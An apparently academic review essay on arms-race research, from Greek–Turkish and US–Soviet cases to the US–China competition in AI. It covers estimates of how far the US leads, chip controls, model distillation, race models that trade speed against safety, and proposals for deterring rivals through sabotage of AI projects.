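Research on arms races boomed during the Cold War, but scholars have largely neglected the subject since (Coe and Dalton 2023). The newer work includes several studies of Greece and Turkey. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2023) looked for periods since 1828 when both countries' military spending grew faster than was normal for that stage of the rivalry. About half of the two countries' disputes between 1957 and 2016 began during such periods. The proportion was 70 to 80 per cent when they used spending per soldier, a rough measure of quality.

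The results for earlier years were very different. From 1866 to 1924 Greece and the Ottoman Empire had fourteen disputes, including three wars, but only two of the disputes coincided with or closely followed a mutual build-up in total spending. From 1930 to 1956 both countries had build-ups but no disputes with each other, because they were arming for the Second World War and the early Cold War. The same increase in spending can therefore accompany either crisis or peace, depending on whom each state is arming against.

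In a follow-up study, *From Arming to Fighting?*, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou (2024) found signs that build-ups may help turn a mild rivalry into a severe one. But many of the wars their theory predicted did not happen. They suggest that deterrence or pressure from the major powers may have prevented these wars.

Choulis, Mehrl and Ifantis (2022), in *Arms Racing, Military Build-Ups and Dispute Intensity*, linked growth in Turkey's military capabilities to more Turkish flights into airspace claimed by Greece, using monthly counts from 1985 to 2020. Monthly counts track the dispute much more closely than a yearly record of whether a war broke out, but frequent incursions are not necessarily a step towards war.

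The main recent evidence for deterrence comes from *Military Spending and War*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that covers 161 countries over 75 years. It found that increases in military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run but led to a small, lasting decline in the long run. Higher spending also reduced conflict between pairs of states, but it made the wars that did happen deadlier. Most of the overall effect came from internal conflicts between governments and armed groups.

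This result concerns how much a state spends, whether or not a rival responds, so it does not directly contradict Gibler and colleagues. A government may deter a weaker neighbour by spending more, but two rivals who match each other's increases may become more suspicious without becoming any safer.

### Whether arming causes war

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that a correlation between arms races and war does not show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Hostility might cause both the arms race and the war, in which case stopping the race would not prevent the war.

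A hypothetical example shows how large a spurious link between arms races and war could be. Suppose that 25 per cent of disputes between bitter enemies and 5 per cent of other disputes become wars, whether or not there is an arms race. If bitter enemies account for 80 per cent of the disputes with a race and 20 per cent of those without one, war will follow 21 per cent of the disputes with a race and 9 per cent of those without. This 12-point difference, none of it caused by arms races, is equal to most of the gap in Sample's data.

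Comparing only rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Some rivalries last for a century, and hostility within them rises and falls. If governments arm more in the worst years, researchers who record only whether two states were rivals will mistake the effect of hostility for an effect of the arms race. Rider found in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) that races are most likely where states are uncertain about each other and have something important at stake. Those conditions could also lead to war without a race.

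Causation can also run the other way, since a government that expects a war will prepare for it. Sample's *Anticipating War?* (2016) found that states in territorial conflicts do make final preparations for a war they expect, but only after their relations have deteriorated over time. She argues that anticipation therefore explains little, because policies such as earlier build-ups had helped bring the states to that point. The order of events is consistent with her argument, but it would be much the same if the territorial conflict had caused both the early arming and the deterioration.

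The statistics are therefore stronger evidence that an arms race is a warning sign of war than that it is a cause. The distinction matters for policy because a government that cuts its forces to avoid a race gains nothing if its rival was arming for a war it already intended to start.

### What spending figures leave out

The dreadnought race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire shows how much spending data can leave out. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, the Ottomans sought two of these battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the senior staff officer Ioannis Metaxas began seriously exploring a preventive war. Then the First World War broke out and Britain seized the finished Ottoman ships for its own fleet, so Greece no longer needed to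 fight one.

The timing rule explains the Greek alarm, since the counter would enter service after the weapon it was meant to match. Spending totals might show that both countries bought ships, but not which ships would arrive first or what the Greek leaders were considering. Spending per soldier showed hardly any mutual build-ups between 1866 and 1924, the period that includes this race. Other researchers found none in the two countries' entire history, despite their four wars.

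### The test of Huntington on American and Soviet forces

*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings, 1974) was an early attempt to test Huntington's claim that qualitative arms races are less likely than quantitative ones to end in war, using American and Soviet forces from 1945 to 1973. Jennings defined a quantitative race as one in which arms grew by an average of at least 5 per cent a year for three years and the rival responded within a year plus the lead time of the weapon concerned. In a qualitative race, new types of weapon made the old ones obsolete every five years on average.

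By these definitions, the superpowers had an intense quantitative race in 1949–53 and possibly another in 1961–68. After 1968 only the Soviets were still expanding quickly by most measures, and the competition became mainly qualitative. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in strategic offensive weapons in 28 years. Meanwhile, American fear of war fell from its Korean War peak, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 per cent in 1954 to 34 per cent in 1973. Jennings concluded that the evidence gave Huntington qualified support.

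The support is weak, partly because Jennings treated rising fear as one of the signs of a quantitative race, and so partly assumed the link between fear and numbers that he reported. If he had counted five revolutionary changes instead of six, the average interval would have been 5.6 years and the race would not have met his test. His figures for Soviet forces were mostly Western estimates, and he had no opinion polls from the Soviet side. He also acknowledged that mutual nuclear vulnerability and the Soviet quarrel with China might explain why Moscow had become more cautious.

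Public opinion is also a poor measure of crisis stability. Tension was falling in the early 1970s while the United States was deploying MIRVs, which increased the advantage of firing first. American spending on strategic nuclear forces did not reflect this change either. By Jennings's figures, it peaked at about $11 billion in fiscal year 1962 and then stayed between $7 billion and $8 billion from 1965 to 1973, while the country developed and began deploying MIRVs.

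A proper test would need many pairs of rivals, including those that never came close to war. For each important weapon, researchers would need to record when each side started work, when it learned of the other's programme, and when the weapon entered service. They would also need to know whether the weapon threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, and what each government believed at the time. Bas and Coe's comparison of nuclear programmes with intelligence estimates of their progress is a partial example of this approach.

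The test should count limited attacks as well as wars. Datasets usually count a conflict as a war only if it caused at least about 1,000 battle deaths, which would exclude the raid on Osirak. The Cuban missile crisis would appear only as a dispute that did not escalate.

Even with such data, there may be too few cases. A researcher would need about 200 independent disputes after qualitative races and another 200 after quantitative ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a 10 per cent and a 20 per cent rate of war. Sample's comparison had 53 disputes after races of any kind. Many races are also both qualitative and quantitative. Jennings himself observed that each new weapon tends to start a race to build more of it.

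## Advanced AI: how large a lead is and what rivals can know about it

Private companies do most of the work in the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI), so outsiders can learn little about it from government budgets. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the American lead by testing the companies' models and counting their computer chips.

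### Whether it is an arms race

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a particular weapon. Many prefer the term "technology race" but accept that such a race can include an arms race in military uses of AI, such as autonomous drones.

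The distinction is hard to apply because the same model can have both uses. A company may make its model better at programming to win customers, but a model that writes good software can also find and exploit flaws in other people's software. A commercial release can therefore change what a state can do to its rivals, even if nobody intended the model as a weapon. This is a severe form of Jervis's problem of telling offensive arms from defensive ones.

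The phrase "the lead in AI" is ambiguous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. He argues that the military balance depends on a specific difference in what one side can do to the other, such as launching a cyberattack that the victim cannot detect or recover from. The available estimates mostly measure the broader, general ability of each country's best models.

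### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually express the lead in months. They give many models the same tests, take the best Chinese model, and count back to the date when an American model first did as well. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. It used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

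Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only hacking skills and only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Commentators and journalists give looser estimates. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* assessed the model of that name, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported the general view of Western experts, and the analyst Dan Wang gave his own figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

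| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
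| Interconnects | July 2026 | Chinese and American models after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| Volz and Metz | September 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 6 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Chinese and American companies | 6 to 9 months |

The most recent estimates put the American lead at roughly six to nine months. At the end of November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave nine months as the upper limit.

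Other reports describe near-parity. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing a Stanford University report, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent. In October a newer Moonshot model came within three points of the best American model on a widely used index, according to the Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A small difference in scores can still represent many months of work. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent, so the test could hardly separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

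The estimated lead depends as much on the choice of tests as on the scale. On the tests that DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained their models on those questions. Its figure of eight months is more reliable, though it comes from a government with a stake in the race.

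Kimi K3 divided opinion for the same reason. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten a recent American flagship in a general ranking of text models, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, the British and American testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Tested on 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of them on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which suggests that a model well behind the leader may already be good enough for some purposes.

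A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving, because the same gap in ability represents fewer months when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were 8 index points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At Epoch AI's long-run trend for the best models, 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures are compatible if the leading models were improving unusually quickly at the time.

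### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out models that companies are using only internally. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the public gap in spring 2026 at less than two months, because a Moonshot model released in April matched one that the American company Anthropic had released in February. But in February Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Mythos, internally. Counting Mythos, the post estimated the true gap at about six months.

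Suppose an American company finishes a model six months before a Chinese company finishes an equally good one. If the Americans wait five months to release theirs and the Chinese wait two weeks, the public sees a gap of only a month and a half. The public gap matches the real one only if both companies wait equally long. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so they can misjudge the lead by a few months, which is a large error when the whole lead is six to nine months.

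### How the technology spreads

AI researchers have traditionally published their methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to favour more secrecy as the rewards of advanced AI become clearer. Open-weight models spread the technology more directly than published methods do, because they give other developers a finished model to study and modify. UK AISI notes that the developer can never withdraw such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

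Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House science adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusations are right, part of China's progress depends on access to American models.

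Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would be faster still. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues from the history of Soviet espionage that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. Stolen weights would save a rival more work than stolen bomb designs saved the Soviets, who still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A thief with the weights would have a finished model and need only chips to run it.

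Chips are therefore the main obstacle to catching up. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Estimates of the American advantage in computing power, or "compute", vary. Segal estimates that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Wang put the ratio at about seven to one in November 2026, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Smuggled chips and computers rented in other countries reduce China's disadvantage and make it harder to measure.

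Anthropic would profit from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so its claims about chips and distillation deserve some caution. However, the evidence for the compute advantage does not depend on Anthropic's claims, and nobody seriously disputes that the advantage is large.

### What outsiders can see

The physical side of AI is fairly visible. A large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply that satellites can photograph. The power supply limits how many chips the site can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, for instance, a site with one gigawatt of power can run about 670,000 of them. Chip sales provide a second check on the number of chips.

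An observer cannot tell from this what the chips are doing. The same site might be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Improvements in software also can't be photographed. If a company finds a training method three times as efficient as its rival's, its 100,000 chips can do the work of 300,000. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and expect rival governments to judge the balance of power differently.

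The closest Cold War parallel is the MIRV, which put multiple warheads on one missile. Satellites could count the silos but not the warheads inside them. Rivals can similarly see a data centre but not the AI systems inside, which can improve in weeks without any construction. Missile analysts could calculate a worst case by multiplying the number of launchers by the largest plausible number of warheads on each, but no comparable ceiling exists for what a given number of chips might achieve with better methods.

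Open-weight AI models are easier to assess than Soviet missiles were, because a rival can test them directly. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 and run it on chips of its own choosing, which the CIA could not do with a Soviet missile. China's open-weight releases therefore give the United States detailed knowledge of Chinese models. Chinese developers can learn less about American models, because the companies keep the weights private and Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from using its models. Both sides know much less about their rival's next model than about its latest release.

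If a company uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, rivals who wait for the release have five months less to work on a response. The company's own government may not know about the model either, unlike the American and Soviet governments, which knew what their own weapons laboratories had built. Segal notes that mainly the leading companies understand the strengths and weaknesses of new models, so officials may be unprepared for a breakthrough in their own country.

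### Whether a lead grows

How much a six-month lead matters depends on what happens before the follower catches up. Some analysts expect much more to happen in that time as AI takes over AI research. Better models could design still better ones, in a cycle that Rendall and colleagues think may already have begun in a small way with AI programming tools.

Suppose two states follow the same path of development, six months apart. When either crosses a certain threshold, its research triples in speed. The table shows the gap between them, measured in months of progress at the old speed, and how it changes if the follower steals enough before the threshold to cut its lag to two months.

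| Months since the leader crossed the threshold | Gap with a six-month lag | Gap with a two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 |

The follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader, but once both have crossed the threshold, those six months contain as much progress as 18 months did before. If theft cuts the lag to two months, the gap between them shrinks to six months of progress at the earlier pace.

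In this example the gap stops growing when the follower crosses the threshold, because both states then move at the same speed. If the follower has fewer chips and its research becomes only twice as fast, the gap keeps growing. A year after the leader crossed the threshold, the gap is 24 months of progress at the old pace, and the follower is eight calendar months behind instead of six. Parrack expects something like this, arguing that the real American advantage is in compute, which will increasingly turn into faster research as AI improves because a state with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

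Several things could stop a lead from compounding or make a large one brief. More chips help only if research is limited by computing power rather than by ideas, data or time to test products in the real world. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies divided theirs. Rendall and colleagues also report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The gap would also shrink if the acceleration ran out. In the first example, it falls from 18 months back to six if each state returns to the old speed after 36 months' worth of progress.

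The evidence does not settle the matter. Epoch AI's index had risen at a steady rate since September 2024, faster than before. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Even if he is right, the lead will grow only if China's progress speeds up less than America's. The estimates above do not show China falling steadily further behind.

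### Knowledge and risk-taking

States that race to build AI may also take fewer safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

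In a model of an AI race, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. With complete enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The danger of disaster rises with enmity, with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much information the teams have.

With two teams, complete enmity and capabilities that may fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the results are as follows.

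| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has too little to gain from cutting safety. Once both teams' capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them. If one team is ahead by 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win. If it is ahead by only 0.2, it has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stop its rival from overtaking it by taking bigger risks, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

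Emery-Xu and colleagues questioned the assumption that the better performer always wins, because research involves luck. In their model of two states, better performance only makes victory more likely, and a "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how much more likely. If one state's performance is better by 0.2, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. The rest of the model is much the same, including the choice between speed and safety.

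They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, it is safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. They also found that races are more dangerous when the loser's carelessness contributes more to the risk of disaster.

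The race for the atomic bomb shows the benefit of information about rivals. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Whether better information would make the AI race safer therefore depends partly on whether leads compound. If AI remains a general-purpose technology with many products and no finishing line, a lead of a few months matters little, and the model implies that openness about capabilities is safer. If the first state to cross a threshold can gain a permanent lead, the race is highly decisive, and news that the rivals are nearly level could be dangerous. A false report of parity could be just as dangerous, so it matters strategically whether a lead is estimated at two months or eight.

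Both models greatly simplify the real competition. They assume that safety always slows development, although an unreliable AI system is also hard to sell. Each state chooses only once, so neither model covers governments that learn of a dangerous incident and slow down together. The models show how a race could put a cautious state at a disadvantage, but they don't estimate how likely a disaster is.

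### Spending a lead on caution

A state that is ahead could use some of its lead to work more carefully. Amodei made this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, suggesting that perhaps six months of a hypothetical two-year lead could be spent on safety. The same share of a six-to-nine-month lead would be only six to ten weeks.

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Bauschard, he argued that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead, because a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. In November, Amodei proposed laws that might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One such wait would use up between a fifth and a half of the present lead if Chinese developers did not wait too.

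This explains why Amodei paired the slowdown with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic had argued in May that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter, accused the company of treating its beliefs about China as dogma.

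China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's plan. From Beijing's position, a slowdown combined with chip controls would preserve American superiority, much as the 1970 American proposal to ban MIRVs would have. Hatz writes that researchers draw a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

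The Trump administration has used the race mainly as a reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far beyond human ability, and that American haste could provoke it to do so. They may be right about China's intentions, but their argument will not reassure officials who cannot see what Chinese companies are doing.

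Competition among American companies is a separate obstacle to slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American competitors, even if Chinese developers were far behind.

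Slowing American AI development might shorten the American lead by less than the length of the slowdown. The newsletter article *America First* argues that a slower American pace would also slow foreign developers of open models, since they learn from American work. This is plausible if distillation is as important as Anthropic claims, but the effect would be delayed, because a follower six months behind would still have six months of American progress to copy.

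Parrack argues that the United States could rebuild its lead after a pause had reduced it. Suppose that American research runs at three times the old speed and Chinese research at twice the old speed. During a two-month American pause, China would make four months of progress at the old speed, and the United States would then need four months to restore its lead. If both countries moved at the same speed, it would never do so. Whether the United States can risk a pause therefore depends less on its present lead than on whether its compute advantage lasts, and Parrack also considers what would happen if the chip controls failed during the slowdown.

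## Advanced AI: whether a state would attack a rival's programme

A lead of six to nine months in AI would matter most if it could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Most writers who expect this think it would come through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. A government that thought its rival was close to such an advantage would have the classic motive for preventive war. Its fear would be well founded only if AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, but the government might attack even if it was mistaken.

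### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. As Rendall and colleagues describe the worry, AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later argued that the ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

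James Fearon, the political scientist who set out the commitment problem in 1995, disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that to escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon its rival could use or a defence that stopped almost everything. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also add decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from the many sensors involved may be beyond any computer.

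A perfect defence would be harder still, because the other side chooses how to deliver its weapons. Missiles can change course at random, and Russia already has its Poseidon underwater drone. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Explosive economic growth would not solve the problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

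A hypothetical example shows how hard a disarming strike is. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. A defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed to about 90 per cent. The attacker would still run a one-in-ten risk of losing at least one city, and the 99 per cent figure would be an untested estimate.

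To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power through AI, the leader would therefore need near-perfect results against several kinds of weapon at once, and would have to trust, without a test, that it could achieve them. Fearon's reply depends on the rival noticing the danger and fielding countermeasures in time. Missile defences are hard to hide, which supports his argument, but better software could improve existing sensors without the rival finding out. The rival would also need time to install decoys and extra communications links.

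Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to help governments plan. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing for it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

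A well-prepared nuclear power could probably keep some means of retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a forthcoming study by Coates that also finds a decisive advantage unlikely. Partial improvements in counterforce are a more realistic danger. Fearon expects them to cause costly new arms racing and thinks they are more likely to lead to war through mutual fear in a crisis than through a planned attack.

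### Whether a government that feared domination would attack

The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. Even frightened leaders would still have to decide that force was a good idea, and he lists several reasons why China's leaders might not. The United States has a large nuclear arsenal, and an attack that crippled its AI industry could hardly be small. Beijing might also prefer to let the Americans build advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case it would want to spy on American companies and leave them running. It might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

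Mueller's RAND colleagues Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also think preventive attack unlikely. Rendall and colleagues cite their work to argue that neither country is likely to start a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, which policymakers may dismiss as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the programme.

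Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more worried. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The usual reason for racing is the belief that the winner will dominate, but a rival with the same belief has a reason to attack before the race is over. An openly declared race is plausible. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that a commission that advises Congress on China made a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation in 2024.

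The two sides disagree mainly about what governments will come to believe, but whether a given belief would justify an attack depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a government considers domination by a rival and nuclear war equally bad. Missile strikes that halved the chance of domination but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war would be worthwhile only if the government put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. For equally effective covert sabotage with a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the threshold would be 2 per cent. If the sabotage reduced the chance of domination by only a tenth, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

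Limited sabotage is therefore much more likely than open attack, and the case against open attack is strongest while the evidence of danger is weak. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Miles Brundage, also in the Perry World House volume, adds that the Cold War powers had years to develop the ideas and contacts that kept them from war, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

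Russia, like China, might attack a rival's programme. It cannot hope to catch up in AI, so it has less to lose from disrupting the race. A state that already had superintelligence might also attack, to stop others from getting it. The leader has the same motive in Bas and Coe's model of the atomic monopoly.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the fear of domination could keep the peace if states managed it well. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks. If those failed, they could turn to open strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. If each side expected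 this, neither would try to race ahead.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a state would stop a rival's dangerous project before it was finished instead of retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme and calls it "preemption", though most such attacks would be preventive.

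MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps and estimates a probability for each:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent).
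- The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (60 per cent).

Together these guesses, all made by one analyst, give a probability of about 25 per cent. Lowering each by ten percentage points would cut the total to 15 per cent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a regime of sabotage threats may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable it would be.

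The threat can work only if each state can see its rival's progress, recognise when to act, do enough damage and keep the conflict limited. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most systematic critique. It tests the proposal against seven standard conditions for deterrence and finds it weakest on the threshold for action.

Outsiders can photograph a data centre but learn little from the image about the AI inside. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it could detect only through those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects with or without inspections, and that most AI companies have lax security.

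In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. Their answer is incomplete because, although secrecy would make any race dangerous, a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence. Debs and Monteiro found that when states can hide their progress on nuclear programmes, some attacks hit states that are not arming.

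Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state act when a rival starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that companies approach this point gradually, by using AI for more and more of their research, so a state may never find a clear moment to act.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose AI does its part of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at the old pace. Research is then twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast when it does 90 per cent, and twenty times as fast when it does 95 per cent. The step from 90 to 95 per cent would double the pace but look minor from outside. Shortages of computing power would reduce these gains, but much of the acceleration could still come before the research was fully autonomous.

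Estimates of how long a recursion would take also differ. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If it took a year and a rival detected it after four months, the rival would have eight months left for warnings and limited sabotage. If it took three weeks, the same rival would not detect it until months after it had ended.

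Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could provoke a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has taken down the American power grid. Ambiguity can deter, but everyone would recognise a national blackout, while a company may hardly notice when its own AI research passes the threshold.

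Advanced AI depends on huge data centres, which are vulnerable to attack because companies cannot easily put them underground. Abecassis doubts that attacks would do more than delay a programme, because developers can go back to an earlier copy of a model and hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

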